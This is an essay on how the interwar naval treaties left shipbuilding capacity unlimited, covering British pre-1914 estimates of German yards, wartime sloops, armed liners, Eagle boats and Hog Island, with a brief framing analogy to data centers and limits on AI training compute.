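# Merchant Shipbuilding Capacity as Latent Naval Power, and Commercial Data Centers as Its AI Counterpart

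## What the naval treaties limited, and what separates a warship from a freighter

Between 1922 and 1936 the leading naval powers signed three treaties to limit their fleets. The first, at Washington on February 6, 1922, bound the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy. The other two were signed at London in 1930 and 1936. The treaties variously limited how much warship tonnage a country could have, how large each ship and its guns could be, and how soon a new ship could replace an old one. They did not limit a country's capacity to build ships, including its shipyards and their workers, or its merchant fleet.

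Latent capacity is civilian plant, labor or equipment that a country could use to produce a weapon or system limited by an agreement, but is not currently using for that purpose. It matters to any agreement that counts finished weapons, because a country can comply for years and still be able to exceed the limits quickly. A similar problem, with a shorter record than the naval one, has come up with artificial intelligence (AI). Some proposals would limit the large computations that train the most capable AI models, while companies keep building commercial data centers whose chips might run those computations.

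### The limits of 1922, 1930 and 1936

The Washington treaty mainly limited capital ships, meaning battleships and battlecruisers. For new construction, it defined these as warships, other than aircraft carriers, that exceeded 10,000 tons or carried a gun of more than 8 inches in caliber (the width of the bore). Article IV of the official text, *Treaty between the British Empire, France, Italy, Japan and the United States* (HM Stationery Office, 1924), capped total replacement tonnage at 525,000 tons each for the United States and the British Empire, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. *The Washington Naval Treaty* (Somogyi and Blanton, 2022) gives 500,000 tons for each of the first two and 300,000 for Japan, but those figures come from the opening American proposal of 1921. No capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry a gun above 16 inches. The totals therefore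 allowed fifteen ships of the largest size each for the United States and the British Empire, nine for Japan, and five each for France and Italy.

These ceilings were for the future, and the tonnage each power could keep in 1922 was different: 580,450 tons for the British Empire, 500,650 for the United States and 301,320 for Japan. The powers agreed to scrap the rest and set a schedule for replacing what they kept. A capital ship had to be twenty years old before a new one could replace it, and the builder could not lay the new keel until seventeen years after the old ship's completion. Apart from two new British ships and some French and Italian tonnage, nobody could lay down a capital ship until November 1931, ten years after the conference opened.

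The treaty limited each cruiser, destroyer and submarine to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit how many a navy could have. In the London treaty of 1930, whose text is in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, the United States, Britain and Japan accepted totals for each class. The United States could have no more than eighteen cruisers with the heavier guns, Britain fifteen and Japan twelve. France and Italy signed the London treaty but did not accept these totals.

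| Maximum tons, standard displacement | United States | British Empire | Japan | France | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital ships (1922) | 525,000 | 525,000 | 315,000 | 175,000 | 175,000 |
| Aircraft carriers (1922) | 135,000 | 135,000 | 81,000 | 60,000 | 60,000 |
| Cruisers with guns above 6.1 inches (1930) | 180,000 | 146,800 | 108,400 | no limit | no limit |
| Other cruisers (1930) | 143,500 | 192,200 | 100,450 | no limit | no limit |
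| Destroyers (1930) | 150,000 | 150,000 | 105,500 | no limit | no limit |
| Submarines (1930) | 52,700 | 52,700 | 52,700 | no limit | no limit |

The 1930 treaty also extended the pause in capital-ship building to the end of 1936, again with an exception for France and Italy. Under the two treaties, American and Japanese yards laid down no new battleships for fifteen years, and British yards laid down only two. Smaller ships had their own replacement ages: sixteen or twenty years for most cruisers, twelve or sixteen for destroyers, and thirteen for submarines.

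By 1936 the limits on each navy's total tonnage were gone. Davis (1936), who had led the American delegation that negotiated the new treaty, told senators in *Statement by the Honorable Norman H. Davis* that only Britain and the United States would accept a treaty that kept the old limits and ratios, and that Japan had walked out after the others refused it a limit equal to theirs. The new treaty (NavWeaps, *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*) still limited individual ships. It kept the maximum for capital ships at 35,000 tons, lowered the maximum for aircraft carriers to 23,000, and barred the signatories from building heavy cruisers until 1943. It also lowered the limit on battleship guns to 14 inches, on condition that every party to the Washington treaty agreed by April 1, 1937. Japan refused on March 27, according to a list of court exhibits in Cultural Japan, so the limit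 went back to 16 inches, as the treaty provided.

The signatories promised to share information instead of setting totals. Each would send the others its building program in the first four months of every year, and the particulars of each ship at least four months before laying the keel. They also had to give four months' notice before altering a completed vessel so that it fell into one of the main warship categories.

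### What the treaties left alone

None of the three treaties capped the number or length of a country's building slips, the sloping berths where yards assembled hulls before launching. Nor did they cap the shipyard workforce, the output of the armor mills and gun works, or the size of the merchant fleet. A few clauses dealt with related matters, but they were narrow.

Article XIV of the Washington treaty barred the powers from preparing merchant ships in peacetime to carry weapons, except by stiffening their decks to take guns of up to 6 inches. The 1936 treaty repeated the rule with a limit of 6.1 inches. Both treaties left the number, size and speed of merchant ships to their owners.

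Article XIX did limit facilities on shore. The United States, Britain and Japan agreed not to build new naval bases in certain Pacific possessions or expand the repair and maintenance facilities already there. But the article exempted Hawaii, the mainland coasts of the United States and Canada, Australia, New Zealand and the main islands of Japan, so it applied to hardly any of the places where these countries built ships.

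Articles XV to XVII applied to shipyards, but limited only the ships they produced. A yard in a treaty country could not build an oversized warship for a foreign customer, and its government had to report any foreign warship order. If that government went to war, it could not take over a warship its yards were still building for another country. The yard could build as many ships within the limits as foreign navies would pay for, and could fill its remaining slips with liners and freighters.

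The limits on guns likewise applied to what a ship carried, so a factory could go on making heavy guns and the machinery to operate them, and a government could store them.

### The parts of a warship

The negotiators at Washington had to decide when a battleship stopped being one, since a power that was scrapping its ships needed a first stage it could complete within six months. Their answer is a convenient guide to what makes a ship a warship. The owner had to remove or destroy:

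- the guns, and the revolving parts of the turrets;
- the hydraulic or electric machinery that worked the gun mountings;
- the fire-control instruments and range-finders;
- the ammunition, mines and torpedoes;
- the wireless equipment and any gear for aircraft;
- the armored conning tower and all the side armor, or else the main engines.

The list does not include the hull, which was broken up later, within eighteen months. Until then, the ship remained afloat as a large steel vessel with no military use.

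The hull was also the part that virtually any merchant yard could build, according to *Planning and Profits* (Miller, 2015), a history of the British naval arms firms between the wars. Few firms could make or fit the rest. The cruiser *Southampton*, for example, which John Brown built at Clydebank, had four sets of steam turbines that developed 75,000 horsepower and drove the ship at 32 knots, according to Navypedia, an online reference work on warships. A typical freighter of the time made ten or twelve knots on a few thousand horsepower. The cruiser's side armor was 114 millimeters thick, and specialist steelworks had to harden such plate and shape it to fit before it reached the yard.

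The gun mountings were even harder to make. A gun mounting is the rotating machinery that carries, loads and aims the heavy guns. It turns on rollers under a great weight, and its hoists bring shells and propellant up from magazines deep in the ship. *Southampton* had four mountings with three guns each. The historian Clive Trebilcock, whom Miller cites, compared the ability to make a revolving battleship turret before 1914 with the ability to make spacecraft seventy years later. The last component was fire control, the instruments that measured the range to a target and calculated where to point the guns.

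A list that British supply planners drew up in March 1933, and that Miller reproduces, has the private firms behind each part:

| Part of the ship | Private British firms listed, 1933 |
|---|---|
| Hulls | 11 |
| Engines | 13 |
| Armor | 3 |
| Guns | 2 |
| Transferable gun mountings | 2 |
| Turret gun mountings | 1 |

The only turret maker on the list was Vickers-Armstrong, which was also listed for hulls, engines and guns. The list omits state dockyards, and its eleven hull builders are firms already known for naval work, so it understates how many yards could have built a hull. By then there were fewer specialist firms than twenty years earlier. Even so, turret makers were clearly scarcer than hull builders, and a country with spare slips could launch hulls faster than it could arm them.

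Much of the work came after the launch, during fitting out, when the yard and its suppliers completed the machinery, armor, guns and equipment. John Brown laid down *Southampton* in November 1934, launched it in March 1936 and completed it in March 1937. During the year of fitting out, the slip was free for another ship.

The work inside the ship was also dense. The building specification for this class of cruiser, held by Royal Museums Greenwich, has a 53-page volume on the hull's structure. The three volumes on electrical equipment, generators and electrically driven cooling machinery total about 310 pages.

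### What the difference cost

Miller compares *Southampton* with a cargo ship of similar size from the same yard. The finished cruiser cost about £2.14 million, more than twenty-five times as much as the cargo ship, which cost £83,500 in 1936. The cruiser's price was not unusual. The First Lord of the Admiralty told Parliament that the 9,050-ton *Kent*, completed in 1928, had cost £2,084,208 (Hansard, 1934).

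Only half of *Southampton*'s cost, about £1.07 million, was for work that John Brown did itself. The rest went on guns, armor, engines and other items from elsewhere. In Hansard's *Royal Navy Ship Construction Costs*, a minister put the cost of a sister ship, *Gloucester*, at approximately £2 million. A state dockyard built *Gloucester* with machinery from outside contractors, and the dockyard's labor made up 16 percent of the cost and its materials 13 percent. The two ships' accounts are of different kinds and can't be compared line by line, but both show that a large part of the cost was for work and goods from outside the yard that built the ship.

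The shipyard's own work was also far greater on a warship than on a freighter. John Brown's half of the cruiser cost nearly thirteen times as much as the entire freighter. The historian G. A. H. Gordon, again cited by Miller, put the labor cost of a typical 8,000-ton cruiser at around twenty times that of a cargo vessel of equivalent size. Even simple escort vessels, the small ships that protect convoys, took five times the working hours of their merchant equivalents. On Gordon's ratio, a merchant yard with enough labor to build ten 8,000-ton freighters a year would need its whole workforce for about two years to build one cruiser, even if every gun and plate arrived on time and the workers already had the skills to fit them. Miller notes that very few firms had workers who could fit out a ship of this kind.

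Doubling the size of a freighter added comparatively little to its price, but a warship's cost rose nearly in proportion to its size. A *King George V*-class battleship was four to five times the size of a cruiser and, at £7.5 million, cost almost four times as much. Turrets and guns alone could make up about 40 percent of a warship's cost.

All these ratios call for caution, because Miller does not give the freighter's tonnage and "similar size" is ambiguous when naval architects measure warships and merchant ships in different units. The treaties measured warships by displacement, the weight of the water a ship pushes aside, which equals the weight of the ship. Their "standard" displacement included the crew, ammunition and stores but not the fuel or the reserve water for the boilers. *Southampton* displaced 9,100 tons by that rule and 11,350 fully loaded. Merchant shipping statistics more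 often use gross tonnage, which measures enclosed space rather than weight. In this period one gross ton meant 100 cubic feet. No fixed rate converts gross tonnage to displacement, so a country with a million gross tons of merchant ships under construction could not necessarily build a million tons of cruisers instead.

Displacement is also an imperfect measure of output. Miller objects to comparing navies by tons launched because the same tonnage could be one battleship or twenty minor escorts, and could have kept a yard busy for one year or three.

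### Two routes to a larger fleet

A country that wanted more naval strength from its civilian shipping had two ways of going about it, and they drew on different things.

A navy could arm or rebuild existing merchant ships. The simplest conversion was to mount guns on a deck that the owner might lawfully have stiffened in peacetime. The converted ship was no faster than before and had no armor. It could patrol, escort a convoy or stop other merchant ships, but it had little chance against a cruiser like *Southampton*. The treaty rules for such ships were fairly loose. In 1930 the powers exempted naval auxiliaries, ships not built for fighting, from the limits if they made no more than twenty knots, had no armor plate or torpedoes, and carried no more than four guns above 3 inches, none of them above 6.1 inches. In 1936 they raised the maximum speed to twenty-eight knots and the maximum number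 of guns to eight.

Rebuilding went further and took more yard time. The US Navy converted the coal ship *Jupiter* into its first aircraft carrier, *Langley*, in 1922. A carrier needed a flight deck and space for aircraft but not heavy gun turrets, the scarcest part of a warship.

The other route was to switch the yards themselves from merchant ships to new warships. This could produce real cruisers and battleships, but it ran into every shortage described above. It worked best for the smallest ships, and building those in merchant yards could also add to the battle fleet indirectly. Between the wars, British warship firms built nearly all the navy's vessels, even the small ones, to a high specification unsuitable for mass production. Miller relates that in the last months before war broke out in 1939, merchant builders took over the very small escort and support ships, which freed the specialist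 yards for harder work.

Both routes left a country at war with fewer freighters when it was likely to need them badly. Arming a merchant ship removed it from trade, and building a warship on a merchant slip displaced the cargo ships that would have been built there.

### Breakout and breakout time

Latent capacity has no obvious boundary. In a letter to *The Times* in November 1933, the shipbuilder J. E. Thornycroft argued that every industrial company in Britain was a potential armaments works. Lord Weir, an engineering manufacturer who advised the government on supply, agreed that a full list of such works would include most of British industry. Sir Maurice Hankey, the secretary of the Committee of Imperial Defence, argued in 1936 that Britain had "no purely armament firms". The shipbuilding firm John Brown is an example, since naval contracts made up only a sixth of the tonnage it launched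 between the wars, though they made up half of its profits.

All three had a point, but a definition that includes boots and chemicals doesn't help in judging how fast a navy could grow. A more useful concept for that is breakout, a rapid move past an agreed limit, whether open or secret. Breakout time runs from the decision to exceed the limit until the country has something that matters militarily or strategically. The decision may come well before the first keel is laid, and one extra cruiser would seldom be enough to matter.

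The naval treaties allowed signatories to depart from their limits openly. A power could leave the Washington treaty on two years' notice, though not before the end of 1936, and Japan gave notice on December 29, 1934. A power at war could suspend most of its obligations. Under the 1936 treaty, a signatory could exceed the limits on ship size and guns three months after giving notice, if a country outside the treaty had already done so. Building a warship could take longer than either notice period. *Southampton*, which was well within every limit and built by an experienced yard, took more than two years from keel to completion. Rivals could therefore expect a fair amount of warning, provided that work did not begin before the keel was laid.

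Breakout time depended on the slowest part, usually the gun mountings or the armor, and no treaty stopped a government from ordering these parts early and storing them. Miller similarly criticizes British policy, arguing that the government could have eased its shortages of guns, armor and skilled labor with relatively limited investment in training and stockpiling in the 1920s and 1930s. A rival who watched only the building slips would have missed such preparations.

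## British estimates of German building capacity, 1905–1914, and the yards of the First World War

The British Admiralty was estimating what foreign shipyards and gun factories could produce well before any treaty limited navies. At the start of the twentieth century, British yards could build more warships, and build them faster, than any other country's. If a rival ordered more battleships, Britain could wait, order a larger number in reply and probably still finish first. Waiting was safe only while this lead lasted, so the Naval Intelligence Department watched the main naval powers' shipbuilding and armaments industries as well as their fleets.

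Seligmann's *Intelligence Information and the 1909 Naval Scare* (2010) reconstructs the department's work on Germany. The staff read German naval laws, parliamentary debates and shipbuilding journals. They had little chance of checking these by spying, because Britain had no secret service until the end of 1909 and the navy received only £500 a year for such work. The naval attaché, an officer at the Berlin embassy who could ask to visit the yards, did most of the checking.

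### The attachés' estimates

Captain Reginald Allenby made the first estimate for the whole German industry in September 1905. Japan had just destroyed much of the Russian fleet, and Allenby considered whether German yards could build a new one. He had visited all the yards in the previous fifteen months. He thought that four of the best private yards could start five of the largest battleships at once and five more eighteen months later, and he called these figures fairly low.

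A month later Britain laid down HMS *Dreadnought*, a much larger battleship that gave its name to the type. Many slips long enough for earlier battleships could not take a ship of this size, so Allenby's count was out of date. His successor, Commander Philip Dumas, toured the yards in the summer of 1906 and produced two new estimates, one for the greatest output and one for the greatest speed.

| Estimate | What German yards could complete | Time |
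|---|---|---|
| Allenby, September 1905 | 10 battleships and 8 armored cruisers, with smaller ships besides | 5 years |
| Dumas, October 1906, greatest output | 9 battleships, 3 large armored cruisers, 34 small cruisers and 99 destroyers | 2 years 9 months |
| Dumas, October 1906, greatest speed | 6 battleships of 18,000 tons, one at each of six yards | 2 years |

Both men were estimating what the yards could do if a government ordered and paid for the ships, not predicting that Germany would do so. Dumas's figure of two years matched the fastest the Admiralty expected of British yards. In May 1908 the Admiralty estimated that Britain could build at most six dreadnoughts a year, each delivered two years after the order.

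These reports caused little alarm in London at first. The Admiralty knew that the heavy guns and their mountings took longer to make than the hull, so it could not tell from a count of slips and shipyard workers how many battleships Germany could finish. That number depended largely on one company, Krupp, which supplied most of the German navy's heavy guns from its works at Essen.

### Krupp and Mulliner

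The best-known source on Krupp was H. H. Mulliner, manager of the Coventry Ordnance Works, a British arms firm. In May 1906 he told the Admiralty, through a general at the War Office, that Krupp was greatly enlarging its plant and had installed machinery that could only be meant for making more heavy guns and mountings. Captain Henry Jackson, who was responsible for the navy's shipbuilding and equipment, wrote on the letter that "a confirmation of this intelligence from an unprejudiced source is desirable." Mulliner's firm stood to gain from any increase in British naval spending, and Krupp's expansion was a reason to increase it.

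Mulliner was right about the expansion, but the Admiralty already knew of it. Krupp spent more than 28 million marks on the Essen works between 1903 and 1908, and the site grew by an average of 5.2 acres a year. The company often let foreign officers in, perhaps to attract orders. Allenby visited in June 1905. The American attaché went shortly afterwards and noticed building in every direction, especially in the armor and gun shops. Allenby's report is lost, but Seligmann thinks he probably mentioned the expansion, because every other visitor of the time did.

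Dumas gave Jackson the impartial confirmation he wanted. He saw new construction at Essen in September 1906, although his hosts denied any special increase. On a second visit, in August 1907, he learned that Krupp was building two workshops of 22,000 square meters each for German government orders alone. That October he told Captain Slade, the new Director of Naval Intelligence, that these shops should be able to meet any future German requirement.

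In July 1908 Slade judged that only a shortage of guns and mountings had kept German yards from building the largest ships on all their slips, and that Krupp's new plant would soon remove that limit. He thought Germany could then double its output and lay down eight or nine battleships a year, each taking two and a half to three years to build. That was more ships than the Admiralty thought British yards could build, although each German ship would take longer.

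Slade's conclusion did not cause a crisis, however. Reginald McKenna, the First Lord of the Admiralty (the minister in charge of the navy), later explained why in a parliamentary answer (Hansard 1909). He said the Admiralty had known about the growth of Krupp and the shipyards in the winter of 1907–8, but Germany needed a large expansion anyway to carry out the naval program it had just enlarged by law. There had been no sign that Germany meant to build ahead of the published dates. Germany would have needed the same workshops for the program set by law and for a faster one, so the Admiralty could not infer from them which it intended.

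### The scare of 1909

Signs of early building appeared in the second half of 1908. In October a Berlin newspaper reported that the German navy had already assigned to builders two battleships that it was not due to order until after April 1, 1909. Captain Herbert Heath, who had replaced Dumas, confirmed the story. In November he added that the builders were collecting material, which took up much of the time needed to build a battleship. The Schichau yard at Danzig, which had one of the orders, refused to let Heath in.

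The Admiralty then turned to Sir Trevor Dawson, a former naval officer and a senior manager at the arms firm Vickers. In February 1909 he visited the Blohm & Voss yard in Hamburg, where he found no unknown warships on the slips but thought the plating shop was busier than the yard's existing orders explained. At Danzig he too was turned away, but from the ice in front of the Schichau yard he saw that it had launched a small cruiser, apparently early, and had begun the keel of a large battleship in its place.

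Dawson also reported that Krupp was buying 1,020 tons of nickel, which went into both armor plate and heavy guns, for the second half of 1909. All the main British arms firms together used about that much in a year. A visiting Argentine commission that had toured Essen and the German yards told the Admiralty that it had seen about a hundred large naval guns nearing completion.

In December 1908, a representative of Erhardt, another German arms firm, claimed to a British officer in Constantinople that Krupp had bought far more machinery than the existing program needed. The aim, he said, was for Germany to secretly prepare mountings, plates and ammunition and then suddenly begin enough battleships to match Britain. This was the most worrying possibility. It would have been a breakout with the slowest parts made in advance, though no treaty then limited either navy.

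The Admiralty used the reports to forecast the size of the German fleet. Britain expected to have 18 dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, counting battlecruisers, and had assumed that Germany would have no more than 13. If the ships ordered early were also finished early, Germany would have 17. Sir Alfred Winsloe, a member of the Admiralty board, wrote in a private letter that the number could reach 21 if Germany did the same the following year. Britain had ordered only two dreadnoughts under its 1908 program. The public now called for eight, and after months of argument the cabinet agreed to a large building budget.

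In fact, Germany had ten dreadnoughts in the spring of 1912, and did not have 21 until after the war had started. Even the forecast of 13, which assumed no early building, was three too high. The number of ships under way was right, but they took longer to finish than forecast. In March 1910 McKenna told Parliament that Germany had thirteen dreadnoughts completed or under construction (Hansard 1910), and two years later three of them were still not ready. By 1910 McKenna was also more careful about forecasts. He declined to say whether Germany would have seventeen at any time in 1912, and denied that his questioner had correctly described his statement of the year before.

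### Manufactured panic or honest mistake

Critics at the time thought the Admiralty had invented, or at least inflated, the danger to get more ships. David Lloyd George, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, dismissed the evidence as "contractors' gossip". Several historians have taken a similar view. A. J. A. Morris wrote that the fears rested on assumption and suspicion, and Michael Balfour and Paul Kennedy pointed out that no German acceleration took place. Nicholas Lambert has argued more generally that the prewar Admiralty used public fear of Germany for political and budgetary advantage.

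Seligmann disagrees, and the evidence on the early orders is strong. At the end of March 1909 Admiral von Tirpitz, head of the German navy office, admitted in the Reichstag that the previous autumn he had promised Schichau the contract for the battleship *Oldenburg* and Blohm & Voss the contract for the battlecruiser *Goeben*. He said he had done so to get a better price. He added that if Schichau had begun work early, it was to keep men it would otherwise have had to lay off, and that the navy still expected delivery thirty-six months after April 1, 1909.

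There is also good evidence that the Admiralty believed its own warnings. McKenna had come to the post as a supporter of lower spending and risked his career by demanding more. Winsloe had no obvious reason to mislead a fellow officer in a private letter. An internal Admiralty handbook still treated the early contracts as fact in January 1913, long after the budget fight was over. The sincerity of Admiral Fisher, the navy's professional head, is the hardest to judge because he changed his arguments to suit the occasion, so Seligmann relies on his conduct instead. Fisher had accepted cuts in earlier years, but in 1909 he fought for six ships and then eight, even though it did him some harm.

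This largely answers the charge of invention, but a department can sincerely believe in a threat and still be readier to believe it because it wants more ships. The Admiralty also filtered its sources less strictly than Jackson's remark about Mulliner suggests. It trusted Dawson, whose firm built warships and made their guns, and so would also profit from a larger program. Seligmann supposes that the Admiralty trusted him because he had been a naval officer. In his favor, Dawson reported that there were no extra warships on the Hamburg slips.

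The Admiralty misinterpreted its information. It assumed that early orders meant early completion, which was wrong, and that Germany had concealed the orders to overtake Britain, which went further than the evidence. British estimates of capacity were also wrong. Dumas had estimated that German yards took two years to complete a large ship, and Slade two and a half to three, but in 1909 they still took 36 to 40 months. *Oldenburg* and *Goeben* were not finished early, and German yards were working too slowly to increase output suddenly.

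Two problems slowed the German yards, and the surviving British intelligence papers show little sign that the British knew of either. The German navy office changed designs hastily and inspected important parts late. Armor also arrived late, because a single combine, Krupp-Dillinger, made almost all of the navy's plate, and because it had no competitor, the navy could not make it deliver on time. The attachés accurately described the large slips, modern workshops and well-run companies they saw. They were right to look beyond the hulls to the guns, but armor was also a bottleneck, and a visitor to a busy armor mill could not see that its deliveries were late.

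Seligmann considers the Admiralty's error understandable. The Admiralty had caught Tirpitz doing what he had denied, and was unwilling to rely on his word about completion dates. Gerald Spicer, a clerk at the Foreign Office, wrote that what mattered about the Germans was "what they can do when the need arises", not what they said they had done or intended. That is a reasonable basis for caution if the estimate of what they can do is right, but the Admiralty's estimate allowed for about twice as many ships as Germany turned out to have.

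### Sloops from merchant yards

The prewar estimates covered battleships and the specialized firms that built them. After war began in August 1914, Britain also needed large numbers of small ships for minesweeping, patrolling and towing, and it had many yards that normally built merchant ships. According to the chapter *Britain's Private Shipbuilding and Ship Repair Industries* (2023), private firms had built about 60 percent of British warships between 1901 and 1913. The yards that built only merchant ships were not as well equipped as the larger yards that built both merchant ships and warships.

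The Admiralty's designers therefore produced a ship that less specialized yards could build, the *Acacia*-class sloop. Navypedia describes it as simple and robust, with frames and plating to merchant standards. It displaced 1,200 tons and made 16.5 knots on a single propeller. Its 1,800-horsepower engine was well within the usual range of merchant engine builders. Its only armor was a light box around the ammunition. It carried two 3-inch guns and two smaller ones but had no turrets, so the yards did not have to wait for them.

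The Admiralty ordered twelve sloops on January 1, 1915, and twelve more on January 12. Thirteen firms, most of them on the Clyde, shared the work, and Barclay Curle built six of the ships. Standard fittings saved time, and the yards finished several ships in 19 to 21 weeks. Five were complete by the end of May, twelve by the end of June, and the last in September.

Later sloops were also quick to fit out. The Roll of Honour website's list of British warship losses gives launch and completion dates for eighteen sloops sunk during the war, including two of the *Acacia* class. Builders completed fourteen of them by the end of the second calendar month after launch. The cruiser *Southampton*, described in the previous section, took a full year to fit out.

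Besides sweeping mines, the sloops escorted convoys from 1917, and Navypedia calls them ideal for that work. The navy also made use of their likeness to merchant ships. *Convoy Sloops*, a list of ships and losses on the website Naval-History.Net, includes twelve of the *Aubretia* class, which were built in 1916–17 to look like merchant ships and used as decoys to lure submarines within range. An outside observer counting warships could have mistaken one of these for a small freighter even after it was finished.

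### Liners armed as cruisers

Arming an existing merchant ship was quicker still. The Admiralty had been preparing to do this for decades, and by August 1881 it had listed 207 merchant ships as possible cruisers. *Operations of the Tenth Cruiser Squadron* (Lilley, 2012) traces how the arrangements developed. By 1891 the navy preferred fast ships with two propellers, many watertight compartments and enough coal for fifty days at ten knots. It also paid some owners a subsidy. The best-known examples were Cunard's *Lusitania* and *Mauretania* of 1907. The government lent the company £2.4 million to build them, paid £75,000 a year for each ship and had them strengthened to take 6-inch guns. When war came, they used so much fuel that the navy found them better suited to carrying troops.

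The Admiralty requisitioned the liner *Otranto* by telegram on August 4, 1914, and its owners converted it for naval service at Tilbury in nine days. Workers strengthened the decks, mounted eight 4.7-inch guns and cut away fittings that blocked the guns' field of fire. They built magazines in the holds, with pipes to flood them. They put half-inch steel plate around the steering engine and protected the tops of the engine cylinders with bags of coal. They tore out cabins to make room for the crew and turned the smoking room into a sick bay.

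At its peak, the conversion employed about 170 people on board, of whom 70 were boilermakers, the largest group. An unrecorded number also worked in workshops on shore. Eleven such conversions were under way that August. Lilley argues that the speed depended on the repair yards and dry docks that Britain's large merchant fleet already kept in business.

The navy soon needed more of these ships. A squadron of cruisers more than twenty years old was watching the waters between Scotland, Iceland and Norway for ships trading with Germany, and by November 1914 their engines were failing. According to a confidential history written for officers (British Naval Staff, 1922), the Admiralty decided to replace the cruisers with 24 armed liners. Three were already on patrol and four were nearly ready. The Admiralty took up the other seventeen on November 17, choosing from ships that were in port or due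 soon.

The Admiralty hoped to have them all by the end of December. Labor disputes left four unfinished at the New Year, but all except one had joined by January 10, 1915. Arming sixteen ships had taken just under eight weeks. Meanwhile, the navy had withdrawn the old cruisers, leaving the northern entrance to the North Sea almost unguarded. A German collier passed through to Kiel carrying the survivors of a lost cruiser.

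The liners did well as patrol ships. In the month from December 24 they intercepted 122 vessels and missed none that the Admiralty wanted brought in, despite constant bad weather. Lilley counts nearly 13,000 interceptions by the squadron over the war. But the ships had been chosen in a hurry. *Viknor* disappeared with all on board on January 13, and *Clan Macnaughton* disappeared in a gale on February 2. A submarine sank *Bayano* on March 11. The squadron's commander, Admiral de Chair, reported five more as unsuitable, so within a few months eight of the seventeen had been lost or judged unfit.

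Armed liners were also weak in battle. De Chair described his as of "small fighting value". Germany armed the liner *Kaiser Wilhelm der Grosse* and sent it into the Atlantic on the first day of the war with Britain. A regular British cruiser, *Highflyer*, sank it a little over three weeks later. Roll of Honour lists seventeen British armed liners lost during the war. Submarines sank eleven, and one, *Alcantara*, went down after a gun battle with a German raider. The Admiralty could fit guns and a little plating to a liner, but it could not do much about the high sides or the engines, which stood partly above the waterline.

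### Eagle boats and Hog Island

After the United States entered the war in April 1917, its existing shipyards were soon full of destroyers, larger warships and merchant ships. To get more ships, it tried to create new yards and, in one case, to use a manufacturer that had never built a ship.

The US Navy wanted a steel patrol vessel that could hunt submarines farther out to sea than its small wooden boats. According to NavSource's *Eagle Class Patrol Vessel (PE)*, which reprints the navy's ship histories, the designers simplified the vessel so that inexperienced yards could build it. Henry Ford, the car manufacturer, advised them to make all the hull plates flat to suit mass production. In January 1918 he agreed to build 100 of these Eagle boats, a number later raised to 112. The Henry Ford's *Research Guide*, from the museum that holds the company's records, gives a tentative price of $275,000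 a boat, plus an estimated $3.5 million from the government for the plant.

According to Roads to the Great War (2022), a history website, Ford was to deliver the first boat within five months, ten in the next month, twenty in the month after that, and then twenty-five a month. On that schedule, the navy would have had about eighty by the middle of October 1918. Ford built the assembly plant on the River Rouge, near Detroit, in five months and laid the first keel in May. He launched the first boat on July 11, by which time the schedule called for about ten deliveries.

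Most of the trouble was with the method and the workforce. Ford had planned to build the boats on a continuously moving line, like cars, but they were too big, and the plant had to move them in steps. Few of the workers had ever riveted or welded, and the supervisors didn't know shipbuilding either. The Henry Ford museum also lists shortages of material and housing. There was no public transport to the site, so the company carried workers there in trailers behind Model T trucks. According to the museum's description of the *Book of USS Eagle 200 Foot Naval Patrol Boat Blueprints, 1918-1919*, the navy made matters worse by repeatedly changing the design, which was difficult for a factory set up to make identical parts.

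When the armistice came on November 11, 1918, Ford had laid 28 keels and launched twelve boats. The Henry Ford museum counts seven boats in commission, but according to Roads to the Great War, only two of the seven had reached the Atlantic coast, and the navy did not accept the other five until November 24. Either number is far below what Ford had promised. The navy cut the contract to 60 boats.

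Yet Ford's factory was by then beginning to work. In January 1919 it was launching two boats a week, and near the end of the contract it needed only ten working days to produce a boat after laying the keel. Ford launched the last of the sixty in August 1919. The boats' flat plates made them easy to build but caused them to handle poorly at sea.

Hog Island, near Philadelphia, was a much larger project, and it built merchant ships rather than warships. The government hired a company to build the yard from nothing. According to a summary in the online archive Maritime History of the Great Lakes, the yard had 50 slips and seven fitting-out piers. Work on the site began on September 20, 1917, and workers laid the first keel on February 12, 1918. That June, the trade journal Marine Review (1918) quoted the builders as saying they saw no reason to change their contract schedule, which called for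 50 ships by the middle of December.

They launched the first ship, *Quistconck*, on August 5 but did not deliver it until December 3, three weeks after the armistice, according to *Hog Islanders*, published by the marine engineers' institute IMarEST. They had launched twelve by the end of the year. The yard eventually built 122 ships, none of which served in the war the government had ordered them for.

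The delay came partly from building the yard and its ships at the same time. *Quistconck* took 1,160,000 hours of labor, the second ship 601,000 and the third 400,000. A planner who judged the yard by its first ship would have greatly underestimated what it could do a year later. Counting its 50 slips in the summer of 1918 would have led a planner to overestimate its output at that point, since it had not yet delivered a ship.

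## Attempts to count merchant ships and industry in arms limitation, 1921–1930

The delegates who met at the Washington naval conference in November 1921 knew that a country could build up a fleet from its merchant ships and the industry behind them. In 1914, workers at Tilbury had turned the liner *Otranto* into an armed cruiser in nine days. The opening American proposal had several clauses on the subject, and diplomats took it up again in a League of Nations commission from 1926 and at a naval conference in Geneva in 1927. By 1930 they had agreed on a few rules about preparing merchant ships for war, but they had not agreed to limit the ships, yards or factories themselves.

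### What the Americans proposed in 1921

Charles Evans Hughes, the US Secretary of State, presented the proposal on November 12, the first day of the conference. Only eleven people had known its contents, according to *Decline of the Dreadnought*, Gamble's (1993) dissertation on British policy at Washington. The United States, Britain and Japan would give up 66 capital ships, including unfinished ones, totaling 1,878,043 tons, as The Sunday Oregonian (1921) reported the next morning. They would then start no new ones for at least ten years.

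The US Senate printed Hughes's speech and the written proposal as *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Harding and Hughes, 1921). Hughes told the delegates that if construction went on, "the race will continue so long as ability to continue lasts." He proposed stopping the building programs rather than limiting the ability to build, but five clauses of the proposal dealt with merchant ships, civilian aircraft or the arms industry.

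| Subject | American proposal, November 1921 | Treaty, February 1922 |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant ships | Rules on the features that would let owners convert them for war | No peacetime preparation for arming them, except decks stiffened for guns of up to 6 inches |
| Parts made in advance | No hull, engine or gun parts before a government had authorized the ship | No ban |
| Vessels easily converted from merchant ships | Exempt from the limits on smaller warships | No exemption, but also no total for smaller warships |
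| Aircraft | No limit | No limit |
| Warships for foreign navies | None during the agreement | Allowed, within the treaty's limits on size and guns |

The clause on merchant ships came last. The Americans reasoned that merchant fleets would matter more as navies became smaller. Ten armed liners, for example, would strengthen a navy with ten cruisers far more than one with a hundred. The proposal therefore called for rules on converting merchant ships for war, but did not specify them.

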